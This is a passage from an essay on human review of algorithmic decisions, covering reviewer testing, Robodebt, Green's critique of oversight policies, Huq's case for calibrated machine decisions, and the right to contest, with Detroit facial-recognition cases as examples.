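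Planting false alerts to test reviewers is safe only if nobody acts before the reviewer answers. In the London trials, street officers sometimes set off while the team in the van was still deciding, so a planted alert could have sent them after an innocent passer-by. The test also measures only how well reviewers compare faces, and even a perfect comparison doesn't show where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

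### Letting reviewers disagree

A reviewer who spots an error may still approve the outcome, because disagreeing takes too long or annoys a manager. In Poland's job centers, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited clerks from changing the computer's profiles. In Australia, the automated Robodebt system compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and often produced debt notices when the two differed. From 2016 to 2019, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices over accuracy, so many processed them without a proper check.

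Regulators can often tell from staffing whether reviewers have enough time. Suppose a company makes 300 decisions a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The company needs 100 hours of review a day, or about 13 people. If it employs three, they have less than five minutes for each case, regardless of the company's policy.

The EU's Platform Work Directive has unusually clear protections for reviewers. People who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the authority to override those decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. These rules are too new to have produced much evidence of how well they work.

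Time and job security only help reviewers who want to disagree with the system. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system that was not, and some received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

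This supports using reviewers from outside the organization, at least for challenges, like the dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### The case against relying on reviewers

All of these remedies assume that a properly supported human can review algorithmic decisions effectively. Green (2022) doubts this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidelines. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others are stricter. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State allows certain uses of facial recognition only if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions.

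Green argues that policies that rely on human oversight have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight expected of them. Second, the policies make it acceptable to adopt faulty systems, because people assume that the oversight works. An agency that would never let an inaccurate program decide alone may buy it if a human has the final say, and then nobody fixes the program.

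Green therefore proposes that an agency justify a system before using it. The agency would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned human oversight works. If the system violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency could not use it even with a human reviewer. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could start using the system only after approval.

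The experiments and trials described so far mostly support Green's criticism. People did not reliably catch a machine's errors in any of them, although the child-welfare screeners did notice some. But Green defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces its output, which is human involvement in the terms used here. His evidence against human intervention is much weaker.

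Green's remedy also depends on how demanding the approval is. Detroit police used facial recognition for almost two years without a policy, until the city's Board of Police Commissioners approved one in 2019. BridgeDetroit reports that the policy required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it, and that it treated matches only as leads. Woodruff was still arrested in 2023, so approval by a public body did not prevent the failure. Green also demands evidence that the human check works. That requirement might have prevented the failure, because nobody could have found much evidence that a supervisor's review protects people.

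Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls the human operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the impact of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show. US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

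Officials can also shift blame this way after a wrongful arrest. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's face search system argues that only the arresting department's officer could be liable for treating a result as grounds for arrest. That is fair if the officer ignored evidence that the suspect was somewhere else, but it is much less fair to blame an analyst whose employer gave her a poor picture and 243 similar faces. Courts and employers should ask whether a careful person in the same job could have caught the error. If not, punishing the reviewer won't make the next one any better able to catch such errors.

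The American law professor Aziz Huq goes further and questions whether people should have a right to a human decision at all. He prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a system is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. For example, about 30 percent of the people it rates as 30 percent likely to miss a loan payment do miss one. Huq uses the term more broadly, for a system that its makers have also adjusted to respect fairness, privacy and equality.

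His argument is strongest for routine predictions from good data. If software wrongly refuses 20 loan applicants in 1,000 and a human reviewer would wrongly refuse 80, a right to have the human decide would lead to 60 more wrongful refusals. Most of those 80 applicants would have been better off with a right to accurate software.

### What only the person affected can supply

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives each of 1,000 benefit claimants a 90 percent chance of having committed fraud. About 900 of them did. The other 100 or so are innocent, and we can't identify them from the scores or from an audit of the scores. One of them may have a letter from an employer that would clear them, but an official will see it only if the claimant can send it to someone who has to read it.

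This is the best reply to both Green and Huq, and it is why defenders of a right to contest want to keep that right alongside audits. Better software would not have revealed that Williams was driving home from work, or that Danielle Horan had paid for her toilet paper.

Audits also do little for someone a system has already harmed. The EDPS points out that when an organization checks only a sample of its decisions, mistakes in the rest can go unnoticed, and the people affected have no immediate way to correct them. Sampling happens after the decision, when a person's benefit payments, for example, may already have stopped.

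As Citron argued, an individual challenge can also improve a whole system. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that Williams's settlement included training for officers and an audit of old cases. However, he had the ACLU's support, and his case took more than three years. Most people with a valid complaint have neither the lawyers nor the patience for this, so relying on such lawsuits to correct a system would be very slow.

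The two approaches can be combined. An agency that has to justify a system in advance could also have to say who will hear challenges, how quickly, and what happens to the contested decision in the meantime. Its permission to use the system could expire after a few years unless it publishes how many planted errors its reviewers caught and how many challenges succeeded. Successful challenges could become test cases for the next version of the software. Johann Laux's proposal, as described by the EDPS, similarly combines written justifications and published test results with people's right to go to court.

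Safeguards should depend on whether the harm can be reversed. A bank can reverse a refused loan within days, so accurate software and a quick appeal may be enough. Police need corroboration before they make an arrest, because a later review cannot undo a night in a cell.

Audits can also identify the individuals affected. Under the settlement, Detroit's police department had to examine its cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face match preceded an arrest or a warrant. If the only evidence was the match, or the match and a line-up, the department must notify the prosecutor. It told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was finished but did not immediately supply the findings. The agreement does not require police to notify the people they arrested, so those people will learn that the evidence against them was inadequate only if the prosecutor tells them. Sending each of them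 a letter would cost very little, and some may know relevant facts that are not in the files.
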